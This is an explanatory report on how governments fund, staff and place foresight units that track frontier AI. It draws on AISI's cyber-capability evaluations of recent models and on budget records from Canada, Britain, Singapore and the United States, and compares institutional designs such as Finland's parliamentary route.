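# Funding and organising foresight units that monitor frontier AI capabilities

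## What foresight units do and what monitoring frontier AI adds

A foresight unit is a standing team, usually in or near government, that studies possible futures so that decision-makers can prepare for them. Some governments now also fund teams to track frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The benefits of both kinds of work come late and are hard to trace, so a unit has little to show when a finance ministry looks for savings. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the prime minister and cabinet, writes in its handbook for officials, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), that the benefits of futures work are often "bad ideas avoided" and that proving afterwards that the work brought them about "will be hard".

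GO-Science runs a general foresight team, and much of its work supports other officials. The team's page *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* lists training for civil servants, a monthly introductory session, a network of people doing similar work elsewhere in government and a service that scans for new technologies. The team also publishes long studies of single issues. Departments that need more can hire one of 35 outside suppliers through a ready-made contract, according to GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*.

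### Four ways of looking ahead

Foresight units use horizon scanning, scenario work, forecasting and capability monitoring to answer different questions, though people often confuse these methods. One example, the skill of AI systems at cyberattack, is enough to show the differences.

Horizon scanning is the regular, organised search for early signs of change. These signs, called weak signals, are developments still too incomplete for anyone to estimate their impact. *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning* (Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues, 2012) describes two approaches. In exploratory scanning, analysts start with a loose set of search terms, gather observations from papers, conferences and blogs, ask experts to pick out the plausible and novel ones, and group those into possible issues. In issue-centred scanning, they start from an existing account of the future and look for signals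 that support or undercut it. For example, a scanner working on cyberattacks might start with a published warning that AI will automate break-ins, list what would have to happen first, and watch for it. *Module 3*, a foresight training manual from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, treats weak signals as the evidence to use when data are missing. An official can learn from them that something may be coming, but not how far along it is.

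Scenarios are structured accounts of different futures, which officials use to test whether a policy would hold up in each. For its first set on AI, drafted in 2023 with more than 70 experts, GO-Science took five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the final five. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. In two of its scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows and capability gets the same low score. Defences against cyberattack generally keep pace with attackers in "Slow Burn", but attackers pull ahead in "Open Frontier", where capable models spread widely. A department that plans only around model capability would miss this difference. GO-Science calls the scenarios tools rather than predictions and gives no likelihoods.

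Forecasters estimate how likely an event is, or how large a quantity will be by a given date. Some express likelihoods in words. Analysts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions to 2027, mainly by improving existing techniques. Other forecasters use numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI in 2031. Their median was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion reported in 2025.

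Capability monitoring is repeated measurement of what AI systems can do, consistent enough to reveal a trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives each model a suite of self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. From the success rates, it calculates a "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, posted in May 2026, reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. An 8-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and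 a 4.7-month doubling time by about 5.9, so the revision matters to anyone planning a year ahead. AISI cautions that the fitted curve is not a forecast.

### From signal to decision

A finding has to go through six steps before it can affect a decision: detection, checking, writing up, delivery, reading and response. The Mythos Preview result went through all six in spring 2026, mostly in public.

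Detection came from tests AISI ran on Claude Mythos Preview before its release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. A general foresight unit can detect signals with researchers who read widely, but this kind of detection requires engineers who can build simulated networks and run AI agents inside them, and someone who can negotiate access with the company.

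Checking a result means asking what else could explain it and how widely it applies. The simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI limited its claim to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered. Subject specialists and statisticians do this checking. In Amanatidou and colleagues' project, expert panels did the equivalent job by reviewing the raw observations that professional scanners collected. Outsiders can also check results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in exploiting software flaws and a less clear practical gain in finding them.

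Whoever writes up the results must understand the tests well enough to know which caveats readers need. A senior official or liaison officer with standing access to ministers should then deliver them, and needs security clearance if the material is secret. In this case the results reached ministers quickly. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary and the security minister cited AISI's testing in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The letter also gave a doubling time, weeks before AISI set out its estimates in full in a May post, so the estimate had evidently circulated inside government first.

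The finding changed at the reading step. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", but AISI's February figure was 4.7 months and covered only cyber tasks. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year instead of nearly sixfold. The ministers may have had a newer internal number, but they still left out the restriction to cyber tasks, so their sentence described AI capability generally. Six days later a director at Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) called the model "incrementally" more capable than its predecessors at exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas the ministers had written "substantially" more capable at cyber offence. This step needs an adviser in the decision-maker's own office with enough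 technical background to notice such a shift.

Responding to a foresight unit's findings is the job of policy officials and regulators, who have powers that the unit lacks. Kendall and Jarvis asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up to a free warning service. Black told operators to assess their risks and act on them, and promised that Ofcom would contact them to review progress. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned leaders that "the timeline is not years, it is months". It is harder to say how much AISI's finding changed, because the ministers themselves said the steps they recommended were the same ones firms should take against traditional threats. The finding gave them a reason to write and added urgency, but whether it made firms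 better protected depends on what the firms did next.

### Money, outputs and uptake

The terms below recur in any discussion of how units live and die. The examples are illustrative, apart from those for output and uptake.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core funding | Money a unit receives each year for its existence and general work | Salaries for a team that tests every major new model |
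| Project funding | Money tied to one study or client, which ends with it | A department's payment for one set of cyber scenarios |
| Secondment | A temporary posting of staff from another body, which often goes on paying them | A hacking specialist on loan from an intelligence agency |
| Minimum budget | A level of funding that keeps a unit in existence but not its full programme of scanning, publishing and briefing | A head and two analysts with no money for test runs |
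| Statutory basis | A law that creates a unit or its duties, so that an administrative decision alone cannot end them | An act requiring a yearly report on AI capabilities |
| Duty to respond | A rule that a named authority must answer a unit's findings, usually by a deadline | A minister's written reply within 60 days |
| Output | Anything a unit produces for others: a report, briefing, alert, dataset or workshop | AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview |
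| Uptake | A decision-maker's documented use of an output, as distinct from receiving or praising it | The ministers' use of that evaluation in their letter |

A unit's core funding pays for the work from detection to delivery, but it can't buy the time other people need to read and respond to the findings. In its toolkit, GO-Science advises involving decision-makers early and throughout, because impact comes much more from their participation than from handing them a final report.

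### What is different about frontier AI

Most foresight methods assume that the subject will hold still for a while. The toolkit allows about six weeks for an exercise in gathering intelligence and several months for building a shared vision of the future. AI has been outrunning that calendar. GO-Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and had replaced them by June 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, and so misses the jump of the following April. Even a single model can move. Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in the first round of tests; a newer version of the same model solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported that in May. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that annual assessments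 will be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. Their study, for the research organisation RAND, recommends following several indicators in real time. (Language models drafted most of its text, under the researchers' direction and checking.)

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often reach their ceiling within two years. AISI was close to that point in May. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A unit that loses the money to build harder tests can keep running the old ones, but it will soon learn nothing from them about the trend in capabilities.

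Companies hold much of the evidence. AISI could test Mythos Preview before release because Anthropic let it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues for compulsory reporting of capabilities and incidents, because without it a company could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew the model existed. Sarma and colleagues worry most about how much AI is speeding up AI research, which they consider the leading indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capabilities. Companies are best placed to measure this effect but have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

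Testing also requires scarce experts and a lot of computing. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and had to rely on expert estimates for the rest. Computing use is commonly measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI caps its standard tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, so ten attempts by one model can use a billion. In work with the company Irregular, AISI found that new models since November 2025 have been able to make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before. A unit that can afford only cheap tests will therefore tend to report that models are weaker than they are.

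Foresight units publish some findings late and others never. AISI kept its February estimate internal until the spring. When AISI first published an analysis of how far open-weight models (those anyone can download) trail the best closed ones at cyberattack, it put the gap at 4 to 7 months and compared this with an earlier gap of 6 to 10 months from internal evaluations. There can be good reasons to withhold such results, since they may help attackers, but then nobody outside can check them or see whether a minister acted on them.

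Foresight units still need the older methods. *The Closing Window* also points out that it is hard to turn a benchmark score into a level of risk, and AISI says its own results do not show how models would fare against well-defended systems. Someone has to work out what a measured trend implies. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), which proposes a monitoring function for ministries, courts and regulators, defines the job in those terms, as detecting when new kinds of harm, dependency or delegation become plausible.

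### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on how a monitoring function could keep its findings reaching policymakers. Budget and staffing records show what a government funded and when it stopped, but not whether anyone read the work. Country comparisons seldom show that an arrangement alone explains an outcome, because countries differ in so many other ways. Case histories of units that governments cut or closed show the order in which things went wrong, but they are few, and researchers chose them because something had gone wrong. Evaluations look for documented uptake, so they miss influence that was not recorded. Experiments on officials can isolate the effect of a format or a message, though usually on choices much smaller than those a minister faces. The record of government AI testers and independent trackers is the most directly relevant evidence, but it covers only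 a few years. Design proposals describe how a unit might survive a budget cut, but whether they would work is unknown until a government tries one.

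## Budget and staffing records of foresight units

Governments seldom publish what a foresight unit costs. Official documents give a budget for Policy Horizons Canada, but for comparable teams in Britain, Singapore and the United States, the public figures cover the much larger organisation each team belongs to.

### Policy Horizons Canada

Policy Horizons serves the whole federal government from inside Employment and Social Development Canada, the department for jobs and benefits. The news site Western Standard, citing Blacklock's Reporter, reported that cabinet had approved a 6% budget increase for the unit. The site put the unit's annual budget at C$3.8 million, with C$150,000 transferred from the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, and C$65,000 from a research council.

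Official documents confirm the size of the budget but not the increase. Communications Security Establishment Canada's *House Standing Committee on National Defence (NDDN) Supplementary Estimates B* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing on the 2025-26 budget, lists the larger transfer. But the unit's core budget was already C$3.78 million the year before, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), which prepared the minister for questions in parliament. The two transfers total C$215,000, or 5.7% of C$3.78 million, so the reported 6% rise was almost certainly the transfers. With them, the unit had about C$4.0 million.

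Policy Horizons' budget may even have fallen in 2025-26. In November 2024, other federal bodies were due to transfer C$500,000 to it, and its host department had added C$1.5 million in temporary funding in recent years. If the unit received both in 2024-25, it had C$5.78 million. With no top-up and only the two reported transfers, its budget would have fallen by 31% in 2025-26. This drop is an inference, because the department had warned that it could not keep the top-up going "on a sustained basis", but that warning does not establish when the payments stopped.

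The unit's headcount is harder to establish because Policy Horizons Canada's *About Us* names a director general and two directors but gives no staff total. Federal averages give a rough ceiling. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses public finances for Canada's legislators, estimated federal personnel costs at C$71.1 billion in 2024-25 and counted 448,000 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees make one). That is about C$159,000 each, so the core budget could pay for at most 24 average federal employees.

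A question from an opposition MP also produced a public breakdown of what went into a single report, *Disruptions on the Horizon*, which ranks 35 possible shocks. The government's answer, in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #336 of the 44th Parliament, 1st Session*, lists three analysts for about 11 months, two communications staff for about a week, C$2,192 for survey software and C$8,463.70 for graphic design. At the federal average, the analysts' time would have cost roughly C$436,000, so outside purchases made up between 2% and 3% of the total. The expertise came from a survey that Policy Horizons sent to about 2,000 people in its network, which drew 491 unpaid responses, 258 of them from the federal government.

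### Britain, Singapore and the United States

GO-Science's page for its foresight team gives neither a budget nor a headcount. In 2024-25 GO-Science was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The National Audit Office, parliament's spending watchdog, puts the department's core spending that year at £3.1 billion and its staff at 2,974 full-time equivalents. A foresight team's budget and staffing cannot be identified from totals this large, which also change for reasons unrelated to its work. The department gained almost 400 staff in a year, largely because of reorganisations in government. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government began merging it with the business and trade department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

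A spending figure for the GO-Science team would leave out much of what Britain spends on foresight, because the Cabinet Office has its own foresight team and many departments run others.

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, sits in the Strategy Group of the Prime Minister's Office. The centre's *Who We Are* profiles a senior adviser, a director, a head and a principal analyst, and lists six outside fellows, but gives no budget or staff total. The accounts for the whole Prime Minister's Office are little help in estimating either, because unrelated items cause large changes in the totals. The Singapore Ministry of Finance (2025) projected that the office would spend S$1.22 billion in the 2025 financial year, up 84.7%. The Strategy Group accounted for S$379 million of the increase, mainly because its budget included money for a fund to finance Asia's energy transition.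 The Singapore Ministry of Finance (2024) listed 1,225 posts in the office for 2024, down from 5,499 the year before, after the government's technology agency moved to another ministry's accounts.

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its science and technology assessment team dates from a 2019 congressional mandate, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, an advocacy piece from the Center for Study of Responsive Law. For the 2027 financial year, GAO requested US$860 million and expected another US$50 million in receipts, which together would support 3,210 full-time equivalents. These figures cover the whole agency, with no separate figure for the team. They average about US$283,000 per full-time equivalent, including non-salary costs.

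| Unit | Nearest budget figure | Nearest staff figure | Body the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Horizons Canada | C$3.78 million core funding, 2024-25 | No total; three named leaders | The unit itself |
| GO-Science foresight team, UK | £3.1 billion, 2024-25 | 2,974 full-time equivalents, 2024-25 | The host department |
| Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore | S$1.22 billion, 2025 | 1,225 posts, 2024 | The Prime Minister's Office |
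| GAO science and technology team, US | US$910 million, 2027 request | 3,210 full-time equivalents, 2027 request | The whole agency |

The table can't be used to rank the units because only the Canadian budget figure is for a foresight unit, and that figure depends on whether temporary funding is included.

### Spending and influence

The Canadian government's answer to parliament also shows how little a cost record can reveal about results. The answer gives the price of the report's layout to the cent. It also lists outputs, including workshops, presentations and sessions at an event called Futures Week. The government said it had not held a lessons-learned exercise because the report was only weeks old, but that Policy Horizons intended to continue the series. Nobody had asked which decisions the report changed, and the answer contains no information about this.

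The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) considers a project's likely influence before it spends the money. Its *Foresight projects* page sets out how the government's chief scientific adviser picks subjects. The criteria include a clear customer in government, good timing, and scope to inform "a significant, identifiable policy outcome". These are sensible criteria and ought to make it more likely that somebody uses the report, but the accounts don't record whether anybody did.

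An audit office can defend its cost more easily than a foresight unit can. When a House of Representatives proposal threatened GAO's budget in 2025, its head, Gene Dodaro, told legislators that the agency's work saves billions of dollars a year, MeriTalk reported. Much of that saving comes from finding fraud and waste. A foresight team inside the agency benefits from this argument but can't make it about its own work. Policy Horizons can't rely on such an argument, and press coverage of its budget focused on its bleakest scenario, in which Canadians in 2040 hunt and forage to eat. Coverage of that kind is easy to find, but it doesn't show that anyone used the unit's work.

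Comparing budgets across units would not show whether funding gives a unit influence. A well-funded unit may be influential because its budget pays for good work, or it may be well funded because ministers already listened to it. Researchers would need records of decisions as well as spending to tell which explanation is right.

### Where the money comes from

Core funding gives a unit the most continuity, since it can hire people for years and repeat the same measurement each year. It does not automatically let the unit choose its own subjects. GAO is funded mainly by an annual appropriation, yet Dodaro said that Congress mandates or requests 95% of its work. The other 5%, which he could start on his own authority, went largely to high-risk areas of government. This arrangement almost guarantees each report a reader, but a subject that no legislator has noticed has to compete for a place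 in that 5%.

Core funding is also vulnerable to budget cuts. The House proposal would have forced GAO to cut at least 2,200 people at once, 63% of its workforce, and Dodaro warned that this would undo the in-house science expertise that Congress had told the agency to build. Congress did not go that far, and the 2027 request still includes 3,210 posts. That is 10.2% fewer than at the end of the 2024 financial year. The request combines 5.9% more appropriated money with 4.2% fewer staff than in 2026, so it is worth checking both budget and staffing figures.

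The temporary top-up at Policy Horizons functioned as core funding until the host department withdrew its assurance. The top-up was C$1.5 million, or 28% of the unit's combined core and top-up funding. Managers can't prudently hire permanent staff with temporary money, so they tend to spend it on short contracts and single studies.

With project funding, the client chooses the subject. The client is more likely to use the findings, having wanted the answer enough to pay for it. However, departments rarely commission work on problems they haven't heard of, which is where foresight should be most useful. Monitoring capability trends also requires repeated measurements, and a one-off project provides only one. A client who dislikes a study's findings can decline to fund the next study, which puts the unit in a weak position to report bad news.

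Pooling spreads the cost between departments and so reduces the influence of any one of them. CSE's C$150,000 was under 4% of the money Policy Horizons had in 2025-26. CSE's chief also sits on the committee of senior officials and outside experts that oversees the unit, as do the top officials of the finance, health and justice departments. The membership list alone does not show that contributing money gives a department influence over the choice of subjects, but it does show that a funder has a seat on the committee that gives the unit direction.

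Pooled funding is vulnerable because each contributor decides afresh how much to give. Transfers to Policy Horizons fell from C$500,000 requested in 2024-25 to C$215,000 reported in 2025-26. The 2025-26 transfers also came late. Canada's financial year begins in April, but the government did not put them to parliament until November, which left less than five months to spend them. In Britain, the Cabinet Office and GO-Science ran a joint horizon scanning programme that has since ended, though its papers are archived. GO-Science gives no reason for the closure, so the case shows only that a shared programme can end while both parent organisations continue.

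Contributions in kind are the hardest to see in budget records. Policy Horizons had three analysts on the project, and the 491 people who rated disruptions for it provided far more expertise than the unit could have bought. The recorded cost excludes their time, and they have no obligation to answer the next survey. Contributors also shape the findings. Slightly more than half of the respondents worked for the government that the report was meant to alert, so the rankings partly reflect what officials already believed.

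### Who does the work

Permanent staff know which warnings a unit gave before and which officials acted on them. Terence Poon, for example, who heads the Singapore centre, has worked in foresight there and elsewhere in the public sector since 2013. But civil service pay and promotion rarely keep pace with what AI companies offer, and technical skills date quickly. Permanent staffing can also make a unit cautious. Policy Horizons states that it does not publish commentary on government policy decisions. This is a normal rule for civil servants, but it means that Policy Horizons does not say publicly whether a policy fits the future the unit describes.

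Singapore also links foresight to planning through Charlene Han, who directs both the futures team and the strategic planning team, which aligns the work of ministries with national priorities. This arrangement makes it easier for findings to reach planners. On paper, though, she can look like a full post in either team, while her time for foresight depends on how busy the planning team is.

Secondees bring current knowledge of another organisation and often a route back into it. An intelligence officer on loan to a monitoring unit may already hold the clearance that a new recruit would wait months to get. The arrangement also distorts the accounts, because the Parliamentary Budget Officer defines headcount as the people on a payroll, so a secondee whose home agency still pays the salary counts there and not in the unit. A team of five with two secondees can therefore report three staff.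 If the home agencies come under pressure and recall both secondees, the unit loses 40% of its capacity while its own budget stays the same.

Contractors supply skills, such as test building, that a unit needs only briefly or can't recruit. They leave with much of what they learned unless the contract requires them to document it. Their contracts are also at risk when a department starts cutting its budget. Employment and Social Development Canada, which houses Policy Horizons, plans to cut spending by C$156.8 million in 2026-27, rising to C$780.5 million two years later, partly by tightening control of travel, conferences and professional services. It also expects to lose about 1,500 full-time equivalents, spread over three years.

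Expert networks broaden a small unit's perspective at almost no financial cost. The six fellows of the Singapore centre include the novelist Ken Liu, the historian Adam Tooze and Peter Schwartz, chief futures officer of the software company Salesforce. Fellows can challenge a team's assumptions, but the unit can't require them to produce a dataset by a deadline. Some also work for employers with a stake in the subject. This will be common in frontier AI, where many of the best-informed people work for the developers. A unit can manage these conflicts of interest by recording who advised it. Policy Horizons did not collect its respondents' names, which may have made them more candid but prevents anyone from checking their interests.

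### The cost of a five-person unit

An illustrative budget shows how having to save money would affect such a unit. It includes pay for five staff at the Canadian federal average of C$159,000 each. The proportions come from the US Congressional Budget Office, another small analytical body that serves legislators. Roll Call reported that the office requested US$76.3 million for the 2027 financial year, with 85% for pay and benefits, 11.7% for information technology and 3.3% for training, consultants, supplies and similar costs. The split of that 3.3% between commissioned work and publishing is an assumption, with the publishing line set slightly above what Policy Horizons paid to design one report.

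| Line | Annual cost | Share | How soon a manager can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | C$795,000 | 85.0% | Slowly, apart from vacancies and temporary contracts |
| Data and tools | C$109,000 | 11.7% | In part, as subscriptions come up for renewal |
| Commissioned work | C$20,000 | 2.1% | At once, unless the unit has signed a contract |
| Publishing and briefing | C$11,000 | 1.2% | At once |
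| Total | C$935,000 | 100% | |

If the finance ministry demands a 10% saving, C$93,500, within the year, a manager who protects every job will cancel the commissioned work and the publishing and briefing budget, saving C$31,000, and cut the other C$62,500 from data and tools. The five analysts will remain, with less than half their tools and no money to publish their findings or brief anyone on them. The unit will still look almost intact in the accounts because 94% of its remaining budget is pay.

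The unit could instead leave a post empty. One vacancy saves C$159,000 over a full year, more than the other three lines combined. The unit could then meet the target and keep publishing, but with a fifth fewer staff. This only works if somebody leaves early enough in the year, and it does the most harm if that person is the only one who can run the tests.

The example probably understates what a frontier AI unit would need. The pay figure averages every kind of federal job, and GAO's all-in cost per post is higher than the C$187,000 here even before converting the currency. The tools line is the bigger problem, because the Congressional Budget Office analyses budgets and the economy and does not have to test AI agents on simulated networks, as AISI does. A monitoring unit that did its own testing would spend a much larger share on computing. If it pays for computing by use, a manager can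 stop that spending in a day, so the unit could stop producing new measurements long before it cuts any staff.

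## Country comparisons of where units sit and whom they report to

Few foresight units publish a budget, but most publish where they sit in government, so researchers have mainly compared their placement. A unit's placement affects who hears its findings first and who can close it. The comparisons generally favour putting units near senior decision-makers, though they contain much better evidence about organisation charts than about decisions.

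### Methods and coverage

The most detailed work is the OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2021), which uses interviews with foresight experts to describe the arrangements in seven countries and the European Parliament. It concludes that units need support from senior officials or politicians, and enough independence to show those people uncomfortable scenarios. It cautions that the interviewees were not a representative sample. Many also worked for bodies such as Policy Horizons Canada and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, so they had a stake in its conclusions.

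A later OECD project helped Lithuania, Italy and Malta design their own arrangements. Through desk research, interviews and workshops, its staff identified 27 functions that foresight bodies perform and six structures for them, ranging from a unit at the centre of government to a network. Lithuania planned a national centre with a legal mandate, Italy trained officials through its school of administration, and Malta ran pilots in ministries. The OECD's *A framework for rethinking institutional set-ups for anticipatory innovation* warns against "institutional mimicry", or copying a well-known foreign unit without adapting it. An earlier study for the UK government (2021) had also found "no silver bullet". This advice helps governments choose a design but doesn't measure whether the design works.

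The Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), a project of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, is the only one of these comparisons that scores countries. Experts rate 30 OECD and EU countries from 1 to 10 on how well the central government can build capacity for foresight and innovation. A regional coordinator and subject specialists review each country's report and scores, then meet with SGI staff to make the scores consistent across regions. Denmark and Finland score highest in the SGI's *Preparedness* (2024), with 9 each.

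These scores do not correspond to where countries place their foresight units. Denmark's entry describes the finance ministry's ten-year plans and mentions no foresight unit. New Zealand scores 8 without a central unit. Spain, whose central unit reports directly to the head of government, scores 7, the same as the United States, which has no central coordinating body. Singapore is missing because it belongs to neither the OECD nor the EU.

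The widest survey is futurist Ross Dawson's *Government Foresight Programs Around the World* (2026), a directory of 79 bodies in 52 countries. It gives each body's host, purpose and, where known, founding date. Dawson's main conclusion is that law and funding determine which bodies survive. Some descriptions come from the bodies themselves, and the categories are loose. The directory describes Colombia's unit, for example, as a general planning office with "foresight" added to its name.

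*Institutionalizing Foresight* (Maharjan, 2026), a seven-page brief for the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, recommends placing units close to leaders and tying their work to plans and budgets. It draws on examples of successful practice and includes no survey of its own. Its best-known claim, that most units remain isolated from core decisions, is discussed separately below.

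The comparisons also conflict on basic facts. The Canadian entry in the Sustainable Governance Indicators describes Policy Horizons as more or less cancelled in the mid-2000s, but Prítyi and colleagues reported that it had over 40 full-time employees in 2021, and the government still funds it. Sweden's committee on technological innovation and ethics closed in 2020 according to the OECD and in 2022 according to the Sustainable Governance Indicators. Claims about influence in such sources warrant caution, because influence is much harder to establish than a closing date.

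Accurate records of where a unit sits and whom it reports to may not show its decline. Policy Horizons' reporting line did not change, but its core budget in 2024-25 could pay for at most 24 federal employees at average cost, compared with the 40 employees reported in 2021. Temporary money may have covered part of the difference.

### Five places to put a unit

Ross Dawson sorts the 79 bodies by how close they are to decisions and how permanent they are.

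| Model | Where it sits | Advantage | Weakness | Bodies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive unit | A president's or prime minister's office, or a ministry | Can reach the people making current decisions | The government can close it without a vote | 39 | Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore |
| Parliamentary body | The legislature | Can examine the government's long-term choices independently | Can only make recommendations | 6 | Committee for the Future, Finland |
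| Commissioner for future generations | An independent office, usually statutory | Can speak publicly for people too young to vote or not yet born | Can usually only advise | 5 | Future Generations Commissioner, Wales |
| Funded institute | Outside the core of government, with its own management | Can continue when the government changes | Has no part in the decision itself | 16 | Sitra, Finland |
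| Intergovernmental body | Between governments | Can give national units methods and training | Has no authority over any government | 13 | The OECD's foresight unit |

Of the 39 executive units, 21 report to the office of a president or prime minister, a chancellery or a cabinet. The other 18 sit in ministries or agencies. Nine countries have more than one body, so they would still have at least one if another closed.

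Founding dates give only weak support to Dawson's argument that the longest-running bodies are those with money from outside the annual budget. Six of the 16 funded institutes (38%) date from before 2000, compared with six of the 39 executive units (15%), but most of this gap comes from a recent wave of new executive units. Among bodies with a recorded founding date before 2020, the figures are six of 13 institutes (46%) and six of 16 executive units (38%). One more old executive unit would nearly close the gap. Not all the old institutes have independent money, either. Dawson describes only Sitra, a Finnish fund that parliament supervises, as having an endowment, and the Japanese and South Korean institutes come under ministries.

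A directory of existing units can't give a closure rate. Dawson mentions four units that governments closed, merged or moved, but calculating a rate would require a list of every unit ever opened. Obscure ones are easy to miss, such as the foresight unit that Health Canada opened in 2006 and closed in 2009, which is recorded in case studies for the UK government. If short-lived executive units are the most likely to disappear from the records, the directory makes such units look safer than they are.

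### Closeness and permanence

The directory implies that units close to ministers get heard but are easy to shut down, while units with a statutory basis last longer but are further from decisions. Individual countries only partly fit this pattern.

Spain's National Foresight and Strategy Office reports directly to the head of government and his chief of cabinet, yet the country experts for the Sustainable Governance Indicators judged that it had limited effect on ministries' working practices and culture. The government that took office in November 2023 still praised the office and planned to strengthen it.

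A patron can also close or move a unit at will. Think Austria, a foresight unit in the Austrian chancellery, lasted only until early 2022. In May 2025, Germany moved cross-government foresight from its chancellery to a new digital ministry.

Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a Foresight Act that puts a Foresight Centre under parliament's own administration, guarantees its independence and gives foresight a separate part of that administration's budget. The centre consults parliamentary committees, but the Sustainable Governance Indicators describe its connection to the executive as only "implicit".

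New Zealand shows the limits of legal protection. The Public Service Act 2020 required the head of each government department to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. ANZSOG, a school for public servants in Australia and New Zealand, noted that the briefings go to parliament and the public instead of to ministers. Dawson cites the duty as evidence that legal requirements outlast offices, but the next government introduced a bill that would free 34 departments from it and require just one briefing, from the prime minister's department, according to the public broadcaster RNZ.

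The government had to make this change in public. The clerk of the House, David Wilson, raised concerns about it with a parliamentary committee in October 2025 (RNZ, 2025), and the committee's report noted that other submitters had questioned it too (New Zealand Parliament, 2025). The *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* took effect on 3 June 2026 (New Zealand Parliament, 2026). Whatever the Act's final wording on briefings, a legal duty less than six years old had been open to revision after one change of government. Because the duty was in statute, opponents of the change had months of notice and a hearing, which the staff of an administrative unit can't count on.

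A statutory office can also fail because nobody fills it. Ross Dawson writes that Israel's parliamentary commission for future generations had the power to review bills, but it stopped work in 2006 when its commissioner's term ended and no successor took over.

A legislature can protect a foresight unit by law without moving it away from ministers, which may be the most useful point in the directory for a frontier AI unit. Peru's national planning centre has a legal basis and sits in the prime minister's office, and it has continued through repeated changes of government. Australia's Treasury, a core ministry, produces a statutory 40-year projection of the economy and the budget.

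Some distant bodies have a strong effect because the law gives them a way to reach someone with power. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations can propose that the country's main rights commissioner petition the Constitutional Court, but cannot petition it directly. In 2020 the court struck down parts of the forest and nature conservation laws after such a petition. This is one of the few cases in the directory that connect a body's work to a specific decision. In Wales, by contrast, a 2026 parliamentary review of the law that established the future generations commissioner found repeated complaints that the law lacked enforcement power.

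According to Prítyi and colleagues, ministries fund Dutch planning agencies, but the agencies have independent status, and civil servants typically turn to them before elections for help preparing advice for the incoming government. This timing makes up for the agencies' distance from government, because their work arrives when a new government is choosing its priorities. An agency that depends on this timing has less to offer when an AI developer announces a dangerous capability midway through a parliamentary term.

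### Finland's route through parliament

Before an election in Finland, civil servants in the ministries prepare reviews of long-term issues that all parties can read. After the election, the prime minister works with a group from several ministries to set the theme of the government's report on the future. The Government Foresight Group, an expert body in the prime minister's office, helps prepare the report. The work takes about two years, has its own budget and staff, and involves outside groups and members of parliament.

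The government then submits the report to parliament, where the Committee for the Future, a standing committee of 17 MPs, prepares the response. Parties can also use the report in their next election platforms, so its findings may come up in a campaign even if the government ignores them.

This route gives the report a regular date and a group of readers whose job includes responding to it. It also involves the opposition, which may be in office by the time a long-term problem arrives. Prítyi and colleagues suggest that involving parliamentarians may secure more lasting support, though the process is slower. They describe the report as a tradition dating back to the 1990s, so habit and cross-party interest help explain why it has survived changes of government.

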